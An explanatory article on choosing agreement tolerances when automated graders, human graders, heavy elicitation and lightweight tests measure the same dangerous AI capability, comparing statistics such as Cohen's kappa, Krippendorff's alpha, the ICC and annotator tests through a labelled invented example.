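# Setting agreement tolerances when different methods measure the same AI capability

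## Four ways to measure one capability, and what agreement means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Many leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

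Evaluators often measure one capability in several ways, and the results rarely match exactly. The agreement tolerance is the largest difference between two measurements that an evaluator still counts as agreement. Someone has to choose this tolerance, and the choice can determine what a developer must do next.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or other action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that most of these policies set such thresholds and check them against evaluation results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs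 safeguards even during development. Legislators have since built on such frameworks in California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Developers describe their thresholds in words rather than test scores. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. That description doesn't imply a particular score, and Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes somewhat further by providing for a suite of scalable tests, with preset performance levels that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Expert testing and more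 resource-intensive outside evaluations then supplement those results, and the final determination is a judgment based on all the evidence.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, preferably before the test. They give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than the real work, but a score of 60% or more means only that the model needs more testing. Real evaluations can also produce one-sided conclusions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model.

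### The four kinds of measurement

A human baseline is the performance of people of stated skill on the same tasks, used as a comparison for a model's score. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

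Measurement with people is slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices up to 156 hours each in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half had only the internet; the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI. The trial was an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people, but the internet group served as a baseline. The main comparison rested on only nine successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Studies done at a computer cost less but are still expensive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten participants without a science background over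 two months, and another 47 with scientific training and programming experience for the coding tasks.

An automated grader is a program or language model that scores another model's answers. It can mark thousands of answers consistently and at little cost each. The remaining expense is checking the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automating can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine scores easily instead of what they set out to measure.

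Elicitation is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompting, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. The EU code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what a plausible misuser could manage, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Heavy elicitation takes engineering time and computing power, and evaluators have no agreed method for it. The UK's AI Security Institute calls it "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. Too little elicitation understates what a model can do, but too much tuning to one test can also mislead, so the Network lists overfitting among the risks. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real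 use.

Another method is the lightweight test, a cheap, quick measurement with little elicitation. Evaluators often use it to decide whether they need fuller testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for "light-weight versions" of the company's main evaluations to confirm that an updated model remains below a threshold. A template from METR (2025) separates lighter-touch from full evaluations and ties both to trigger points in a model's development and deployment. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) permits a less advanced method only where it can conclusively rule out the risk. This condition is demanding because a low score is good evidence of weakness only if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance to do well, and a lightweight test by design includes little of the elicitation needed for that.

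These four kinds of measurement differ in who performs the tasks, who grades the answers and how much elicitation goes into the attempt, so they do not lie on one scale from worse to better. An evaluator can vary each of these while holding the others fixed. For example, a heavily elicited run can be graded by humans, by an automated grader or by both, and a human baseline needs a grader too. McCaslin and colleagues accordingly keep grading, elicitation and baselines separate in their checklist, and they also ask how the evaluators elicited the human performance.

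The form of the question also matters. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) contrasts naming the capital of Laos unaided with picking it from a list of four cities. Both tasks test geography, but they yield different kinds of evidence.

### Correlation, bias and scatter

Suppose human graders give four models scores of 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%, and an automated grader gives the same models 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, the highest possible value. But the automated score is 10 points higher for every model, so the two methods disagree under any tolerance smaller than 10 points. If the threshold is 50%, the second model falls below it with human grading and above it with automated grading.

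Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along some straight line, while agreement requires them to lie on the line where both methods give the same value. Bland and Altman (1986) made this argument in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, written for doctors, who had been using correlation to judge whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Altman and Bland's later retrospective, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, explains that doubling every reading from one instrument does not change the correlation.

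Their original paper gives another reason for caution, which is that correlation depends on how varied the sample is. Two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out had a correlation of 0.94 across all 17 people tested, but only 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. The correlation was lower within each group because the range of readings was narrower, not because the meters performed worse. An evaluator who runs two graders on models ranging from very weak to very strong should therefore expect a high correlation, and should not treat it as strong evidence that the graders agree.

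The differences between the scores are more informative. For each item *i*, let *dᵢ* be the score from one method minus the score from the other. The bias is the average of the *dᵢ*, and the scatter is their spread around that average, usually expressed as a standard deviation. The grader that always adds 10 points has a bias of 10 and no scatter. If a grader instead adds 10 points to half the models and subtracts 10 from the other half, its bias is zero even though every score is off by 10 points. Bland and Altman's two meters were close to this second case. Their average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, and for some people the meters differed by about 80. Bland and Altman judged discrepancies of that size unacceptable for clinical use.

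An evaluator can subtract a stable bias once it is known, but cannot correct a single reading for scatter. When results are totaled over many tasks, scatter errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the bias remains.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. Its numbers describe no real model, and the later sections return to them.

A developer tests a model on 100 tasks. Human experts succeeded on 50% of the same tasks, and the developer has set its capability threshold at that score, so a model that scores 50% or more has crossed it. The developer runs the model once with heavy elicitation and once as a lightweight test. An automated grader scores both runs, and a separate group of human experts scores only the heavy run.

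| Run | Automated grader | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy elicitation | 58% | 49% |
| Lightweight test | 44% | no score |

On the heavy run, the two kinds of grader had the same 100 answers in front of them. Their decisions divide as follows.

| | Human graders pass | Human graders fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader passes | 46 | 12 | 58 |
| Automated grader fails | 3 | 39 | 42 |
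| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Agreement on single items looks respectable, with 85 matching decisions out of 100 (46 joint passes and 39 joint fails). In 12 of the 15 mismatches, the automated grader passed an answer that the human graders failed, and in the other three it failed an answer that they passed. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the bias is (12 − 3)/100, or 9 percentage points in the model's favour, and the standard deviation of the item differences is about 0.38.

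Agreement on totals is separate from agreement on items. If the table instead had 37 joint passes, 39 joint fails, and 12 answers that each side alone passed, both totals would be 49%, but agreement on items would drop from 85 to 76. A developer who needs only the overall score might prefer this second grader, while one who wants to know which tasks the model can do, perhaps because some are far more dangerous than others, would prefer the first.

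Whether methods agree on a verdict depends on where the threshold lies. Scores of 90% and 81% are also 9 points apart, but both are clearly above a 50% threshold. In the invented case, the automated and human graders' scores fall on either side of it. The automated grader's 58% puts the model above the threshold, so the developer must act. The human graders' 49% puts it below, although one more pass would have reversed that verdict. The lightweight test's 44% also puts it below, and a developer who had run only that test might have stopped there.

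The gaps between these three numbers have different causes. The 9-point gap between 58% and 49% comes from changing only the grader, and the 14-point gap between 58% and 44% comes from changing only the elicitation. The 5-point gap between 49% and 44% is the least informative because both change, and their effects partly offset each other. The example doesn't show whether the automated grader also scored the lightweight run 9 points higher than human graders would have. If it did, human graders would have given that run about 35%, and the gap between the two runs under human grading would be 14 points.

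A tolerance of 10 points would count the two gradings of the heavy run as agreeing even though they give opposite verdicts. A tolerance of 5 would reject that pair but accept 49% and 44%, which share neither a grader nor a level of elicitation. There are six main views on how to choose the number, or on whether to choose one at all:

- Evaluators should compute an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce, and accept a method that clears a conventional cutoff.
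- Since human experts disagree among themselves, an automated grader may differ from them by as much as they differ from one another.
- The tolerance should come from the decision at stake, so that evaluators compare the largest harmless difference with the limits of agreement, a range that should hold about 95% of the differences between two methods.
- No tolerance means anything until evaluators have checked for measurement invariance, the property that equal ability yields equal expected scores under either method.
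- Where evaluators can estimate how a method errs, they should correct its scores instead of tolerating the error.
- When a mistake could be catastrophic, the developer should act on the highest credible result, even if the other measurements fall below the threshold.

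## Using fixed cutoffs for agreement coefficients

The simplest way to set a tolerance is to accept any automated grader whose agreement coefficient exceeds a cutoff that other researchers already use.

Fixed cutoffs are useful mainly because they limit the evaluator's discretion. A developer who has just seen one grader give a model 58% and another give it 49% has a reason to favour whichever tolerance leads to the more convenient verdict. A conventional cutoff was published before the test began, so nobody chose it to suit the result, and outsiders can check whether the grader met it. Shared cutoffs also let readers compare graders across studies and companies. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue for a single standard coefficient partly on these grounds, citing a count of 43 different measures for unordered categories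 alone. With that many measures and no agreed minimum, a motivated evaluator could probably find a measure and cutoff that make a grader look good.

An agreement coefficient needs two methods that judge the same items. In the invented example, it can compare the two gradings of the heavily elicited run, but not a model with a human baseline, because they produce different answers. A coefficient could show whether the model and the humans succeed on the same tasks, but not whether anyone graded their answers correctly.

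### The four coefficients

Let *a* be the number of answers that both graders pass, *b* the number that only the automated grader passes, *c* the number that only the human graders pass, and *d* the number that both fail. In the invented example these are 46, 12, 3 and 39, out of *n* = 100.

**Percent agreement** is (*a* + *d*)/*n*, here 85%. Hayes and Krippendorff reject it because only its upper end has a clear meaning. Two graders who work independently will almost never disagree on every item, so 0% is not a realistic floor, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much better 85% is than guessing.

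**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the matches that two unrelated graders with the same pass rates would produce:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. The automated grader passes 58% of answers and the human graders pass 49%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.58 × 0.49 = 28.4% of answers and both would fail 0.42 × 0.51 = 21.4%, so *pₑ* is about 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.70.

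**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. Its general form, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets out, is:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from all graders' pooled verdicts. The two graders gave 107 passes and 93 fails in all, so a random pair of verdicts would differ about half the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.50, again about 0.70.

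Alpha also works with more than two graders, with missing verdicts and with ordered scores. The evaluator has to specify what kind of scores they are, and this choice can change alpha considerably. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 with the points treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unordered categories, because most disagreements were only one point apart.

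**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is for numerical scores, such as marks out of ten. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between graders and leftover error. For *n* items and *k* graders, the version that measures the absolute agreement of single graders is:

ICC = (*MSᵢ* − *MSₑ*) / [*MSᵢ* + (*k* − 1)*MSₑ* + (*k*/*n*)(*MSᵣ* − *MSₑ*)]

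The three *MS* terms are mean squares, which measure variation between items (*MSᵢ*), variation between graders (*MSᵣ*), and the remaining variation (*MSₑ*). A "consistency" version drops the last term of the denominator and so ignores any constant offset between graders. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes a consistency ICC that exceeds the absolute-agreement ICC as a sign of bias.

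The automated grader in the previous section scored all four models 10 points too high. Its scores give a consistency ICC of 1 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.88. The bias lowers the absolute-agreement ICC, but 0.88 still sounds reassuring, even though the grader put one of the four models on the wrong side of a 50% threshold.

### Where the cutoffs come from

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect", while lower values are "fair", "slight" or "poor". Their example was two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.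 Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing this example, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". They did not argue that "substantial" agreement is enough for any particular purpose.

Krippendorff's cutoffs have somewhat more justification. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his 2004 textbook, which describes an alpha of at least 0.800 as customary and 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable. The 0.8 cutoff goes back to his 1980 remark that in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, correlations between coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when coders' reliability fell below that level.

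That reason holds for content analysis, where scatter can hide the relationships between variables that analysts look for. But an evaluator with a capability threshold needs to know whether a total falls above or below it, and a constant bias is usually a greater danger to that judgment than scatter.

For the ICC, many researchers follow Koo and Li (2016). *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports their guideline as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9, and excellent above 0.9. Koo and Li offered these bands as guidance and did not derive them from the consequences of an error. They also ask authors to report which version of the ICC they computed and its confidence interval.

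The invented grader's kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, while its alpha of 0.70 is below Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.800 but above his lower cutoff of 0.667. An evaluator who had not chosen a convention in advance could report the grader as good, unacceptable or provisionally usable, and cite a respectable source for each. Fixed cutoffs therefore impose discipline only if the evaluator chooses both the coefficient and the cutoff before grading begins.

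*Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) looked at seven recent clinical studies. Four did not make clear where their cutoffs came from, and the other three each used a different source. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on recorded speech, attributes cutoffs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75 to Koo and Li. Under those cutoffs, an ICC of 0.80 would count as excellent instead of good.

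Researchers can also reach a cutoff by repeating the ratings. In *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*, two reviewers whose trial ratings fell short of an ICC of 0.75 discussed their largest differences and re-rated the items until they reached it, and only then began the formal evaluation. This is a sensible way to train reviewers, but it is weaker evidence of reliability. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that letting coders settle their doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement. The same thing could happen with an automated grader if a developer kept rewriting its instructions against one set of human verdicts until kappa reached the cutoff. Measuring kappa on a fresh set of answers would guard against this.

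Fixed cutoffs can also mislead when samples are small. In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, the statistician Kilem Gwet (2014) notes that a coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" on every scale he knows of, yet with ten subjects, two raters and two categories it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In his simulations, the usual method sometimes labelled random ratings "Excellent". Small samples are still common. For example, the 2026 study *Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults* applied Koo and Li's bands to a retest with 20 volunteers.

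Gwet keeps the bands but has researchers calculate the probability that the true coefficient lies in each one, then add these probabilities from the top band down until the total passes 95%. The coefficient gets the label of the band where the total passes 95%. For the invented grader, the standard error of kappa is about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84. The probability that the true kappa is above 0.60 is about 93%, just short of 95%, so the grader drops from "substantial" to "moderate". Hayes and Krippendorff's similar remedy is to report the probability that the true alpha is below the required minimum. In their newspaper example, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

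Both remedies deal with imprecision, but they don't justify the cutoff itself. Beckler and colleagues tried to justify one by simulating 4,900 evaluators with different kinds of error and finding the worst error compatible with each level of alpha. They then tested trained people who timed events in a video. Everyone scored above 0.9, well above the customary 0.8, but the cutoff Beckler and colleagues had derived still excluded one person whose errors were relatively large.

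### When passes are rare

Suppose the developer gives the same automated and human graders a much harder set of 100 tasks. Both pass 2 answers, the automated grader alone passes 12, the human graders alone pass 3, and both fail 83. Agreement is still 85%. But graders who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance, and *pₑ* is now 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95, or 0.824. Kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824), or about 0.15, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale.

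Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern, known as the kappa paradox, in 1990. To address it, Gwet published a coefficient called AC1 in 2008, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that graders agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they can't be guessing often if nearly all their verdicts are the same. With two categories and an average pass rate of π, his estimate of chance agreement is *pₑ* = 2π(1 − π). On the hard tasks π is 0.095, so *pₑ* is only 0.17 and AC1 is 0.82.

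| | Original tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | 58% | 14% |
| Human score | 49% | 5% |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The trouble with AC1 is that it can be high even when graders' verdicts are unrelated. If two graders each fail 90% of answers at random without reading them, they will agree on 82%. Their kappa is zero, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.78. Hayes and Krippendorff had already set out the basis for this objection in 2007. They require that a coefficient be zero when verdicts are statistically unrelated to the items, and they reject an older measure, Bennett's S, partly because rarely used categories inflate it.

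Which coefficient is right for the hard tasks depends on what the developer wants to know. Kappa is the fairer measure for finding out which tasks the model can do, because the automated grader passed 14 answers and the human graders confirmed only two of them. The automated grader is adequate for checking whether the model scores above 50%, since its result of 14% and the human graders' 5% are both far below that threshold.

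The table also shows that the automated grader's scores are 9 points too high on both sets of tasks. This error reverses the verdict on the original tasks, where kappa is 0.70, but not on the hard tasks, where kappa is 0.15. A developer who accepted only graders with a kappa above 0.6 would therefore accept this one on the tasks where its error changes the verdict and reject it on the tasks where it doesn't.

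Samples also need to be larger when passes are rare. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide to software for coding texts, suggests coding enough material for each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. On the hard tasks, chance would produce 0.7 joint passes per hundred answers, so the developer would need more than 700 answers to expect five.

### Lenient graders, strict graders and abstentions

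Evaluators of language models now routinely report these coefficients, often several at once. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) audited 24 papers that use language models as graders. They found that the choice of coefficient varied with the type of score, and that authors handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals differently and almost never explained why.

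Rao and Callison-Burch point out that when every verdict is a pass or a fail, five popular statistics are the same number: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's, for example, is Pearson's applied to ranks, and when scores take only two values, converting them to ranks just rescales and shifts them, which doesn't change the correlation. They warn that reporting three of these statistics side by side makes one piece of evidence look like three. The warning is sound, but it applies to few of the audited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch class only three of the 24 as mainly binary, and the papers that report several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, where the statistics differ.

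Kappa is the exception, and its relation to phi is informative. The two formulas are:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

Kappa and phi have the same numerator apart from a factor of two. When agreement is better than chance, kappa equals phi if the two graders have the same pass rate and is smaller if they don't, so the gap between the coefficients shows how much the pass rates differ. On the original tasks, phi is 0.71 and kappa is 0.70.

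The gap matters because kappa alone can move in the wrong direction. The hard tasks had 2 joint passes, 83 joint fails and 15 mismatches. If the automated grader alone passes eight of the mismatched tasks and the human graders alone pass seven, their total pass rates are 10% and 9%, and kappa and phi are both 0.13. If the automated grader alone passes all 15, the totals are 17% and 2%. Kappa then rises to 0.18, because graders with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason, and alpha is 0.13 in both cases. Phi rises to 0.32, so an evaluator who reports it next to kappa will at least see that something is wrong.

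Even the gap does not show which grader is more lenient, because swapping *b* and *c* leaves it unchanged, along with every coefficient in this section except the ICC. On the original tasks, the swap would give the automated grader 49% and the human graders 58%, with kappa still at 0.70. For a dangerous capability, the two cases involve very different mistakes. If the human graders are right, the automated grader raises a false alarm in the original case, and after the swap it misses a model that has crossed the threshold.

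Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of matches and mismatches, or at least precision and recall. Precision is the share of the automated grader's passes that the human graders confirm, and recall is the share of the human graders' passes that the automated grader finds. Precision is 79% and recall is 94% in the original case, and the two figures swap after the trade. Publishing the table's four counts takes little effort, and there seems to be no good reason for a developer to omit them.

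Agreement coefficients also depend on how evaluators treat abstentions. When an automated grader answers that it cannot assess an item, evaluators may drop the item, count it as a fail, or keep "cannot assess" as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch show that these three methods measure different things. Dropping items measures agreement only on those that both graders assessed, which may well be the easier ones. In their worked example of 100 items, dropping abstentions leaves 70 items, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting them as fails gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping the third category gives 60% and 0.37.

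The kappas are close, but the treatment of abstentions can change the model's score much more. In that example, each grader passes 45 of the 100 items if abstentions count as fails, and 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, if the evaluator drops them. With a threshold of 50%, the model would fall below it in the first case and above it in the second, even though the two graders' totals match exactly.

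Rao and Callison-Burch also ask authors to report how they combined results. A grader that marks several criteria for each answer can agree with humans on the common, easy criteria and fail on a rare, hard one. Pooling every decision lets the common criteria dominate, while computing agreement for each criterion and then averaging gives the rare one equal weight. Artstein, writing about the annotation of language data, goes further, arguing that researchers should use agreement studies to explore patterns in the data instead of merely accepting or rejecting a scheme.

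### The grading scale

A fixed cutoff also assumes that incidental details of the grading form do not affect the coefficient. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such detail, the range of the scale, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the narrower scales did not force coarser scores. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

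All three values are "good" by Koo and Li's bands, and differences this small might disappear in a larger sample. The scale made more difference on some individual benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods, the ICC was 0.565 with the 0–5 scale and 0.404 with 0–10. On SummEval, a set of summaries, it was 0.582 and 0.463. In both cases, switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moves the result from "moderate" to "poor". On MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, the 0–10 scale gave higher agreement. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these figures are rough, but they are a good reason to fix the grading scale along with the cutoff.

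The pooled figure hides the weak benchmarks, and the ICC itself can mislead, as kappa can when passes are rare. On the 0–5 scale, the human and model averages differed by 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and by 10.2% on STS-B, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Yet the ICC was 0.517 on MT-Bench and 0.905 on STS-B. Like a correlation, the ICC depends on how much the items vary, so even small disagreements produce a low value when the items differ little in quality. Under Koo and Li's bands, the grading of MT-Bench would count as moderate and that of STS-B as excellent, although the human and model scores were closer on average on MT-Bench.

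## Using disagreement among human experts as the yardstick

A fixed cutoff requires the same agreement on every task, however hard the task is to grade. Experts nearly always agree when they check a calculation, but may often disagree about whether a laboratory plan would work. An evaluator can allow for this by basing the tolerance on how often experts agree with each other. If two qualified experts agree on 85% of answers, the argument goes, nobody can expect an automated grader to match either of them more often than that. A grader that reaches 85% is as good as another expert, and its remaining disagreements are tolerable.

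A tolerance based on disagreement among human experts comes from data and adjusts to the difficulty of the task. It also fits the choice developers usually face, which is whether to use the program or hire one more person. However, like an agreement coefficient, it applies only to grading and cannot help with gaps caused by elicitation.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They recommend at least three human graders, or annotators, and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For pass/fail verdicts, the test works as follows:

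1. Leave out one expert. For each item, find the share of the remaining experts who agree with the automated grader, and the share who agree with the left-out expert.
2. Compute two advantage probabilities. The grader's, *ρ_f*, is the share of items on which it matches the remaining experts at least as well as the left-out expert does. The expert's, *ρ_h*, is the share on which the expert does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
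3. Test the difference, *d̄* = *ρ_h* − *ρ_f*, against a tolerance ε. With *n* items and a standard deviation *s* of the item differences, the test statistic is *t* = (*d̄* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*). The grader "wins" against this expert if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that its deficit is smaller than ε.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for multiple tests, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% or less.
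5. Compute the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the grader wins. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The grader fails unless there is enough evidence for a win, so a small sample makes failure more likely. But when ε is positive, the grader can win even if it matches the other experts less often than the expert it is compared with does.

Suppose three experts and an automated grader mark 100 answers. One expert's marks match those of the other two experts more closely than the grader's do on 17 answers, the grader's match more closely on 9, and the two tie on 74. The expert does at least as well as the grader on 91 answers, and the grader does at least as well as the expert on 83, so *ρ_h* is 0.91, *ρ_f* is 0.83 and the mean difference is 0.08. The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 0.05.

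| Tolerance | Test statistic | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.20 | (0.08 − 0.20)/0.05 = −2.4 | about 0.01 | Pass |
| ε = 0.15 | (0.08 − 0.15)/0.05 = −1.4 | about 0.08 | Fail |

If leaving out each of the other experts in turn gives the same figures, the correction lowers the significance cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.027, which changes neither result. The winning rate is then 1 at the larger tolerance and 0 at the smaller one. With 200 answers in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.035, so the grader would also pass at the 0.15 tolerance.

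Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human graders are trusted experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as students or trained workers, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The grader above would therefore pass if the developer called its three human graders experts, but fail if it called them skilled annotators.

These values come partly from an experiment in which Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four language models across ten datasets. Below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except a set of restaurant ratings. Above 0.3, every model passed, except on the SummEval summaries and, for one model, on a set of picture descriptions. Between these values, almost any grader they tried could pass or fail depending on the ε the evaluator picks. The experiment does not show which values are safe.

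Results also varied within datasets. When the models graded images of skin lesions, all of them passed for color-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. As with agreement coefficients, a pooled result can hide such weaknesses.

### Later uses and a different margin

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested the method on automated scoring of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. That is about 56 attempts per criterion, so a mediocre grader had many chances to pass by luck. The correction in step 4 accounts for comparing a grader with several experts, but not for searching through many graders, so a developer who picks the best of many should test it again on fresh answers.

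The test also needs enough verdicts from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate only ten pairs each, which left the individual tests too weak to give a meaningful winning rate, so it reported the average advantage probability instead.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this obstacle. Their procedure repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts for each item, replaces one verdict with the automated grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the grader may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%, with an adjustment for panel size. If *R_h* is the human panel's alpha, the margin is:

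ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R_h*)

In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, this test separated better graders from worse ones more successfully than the original did. On 20 real datasets, language models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each raised that to 47%.

Omar and colleagues also describe the Statistical Turing Test, which bases its margin on the gap in agreement between two groups of people. This is perhaps the purest use of human disagreement as a yardstick. But it tests for equivalence, so it can reject a grader for agreeing with people too well.

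The two annotator tests come from overlapping teams but handle poor human agreement in opposite ways. In 2025, Calderon and colleagues recommended a smaller margin, ε, when human graders agree less, because unreliable people are a weak standard of comparison. In 2026, Omar and colleagues instead set a margin that grows as agreement falls, from 0.01 when human alpha is 0.9 to 0.07 when alpha is 0.3. They reason that harder or more subjective tasks produce more variation. The two margins use different units, so only their directions can be compared, not their sizes. A smaller margin makes sense when graders disagree because they are careless, and a larger one when the material is hard, but an evaluator can't tell from an agreement coefficient which cause is at work. Omar and colleagues limit the problem by advising against their test where human agreement is below 0.2.

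### Three recent comparisons

Three recent benchmarks report how often experts or other human graders agree with each other and with an automated grader. They are practical examples of this yardstick, though they cover professional work and chatbots' social behavior rather than dangerous capabilities.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare AI models' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts. It averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and the automated grader. These averages exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not handle reliably.

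The 5-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that picked winners by tossing a coin would score 50% under this formula. The automated grader was therefore about three-quarters of the way from chance to the human level. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

They also found that agreement was highest for less capable models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models approach a capability threshold set near expert level, experts disagree more about their work, so a tolerance based on that disagreement widens when the evaluator most needs precision.

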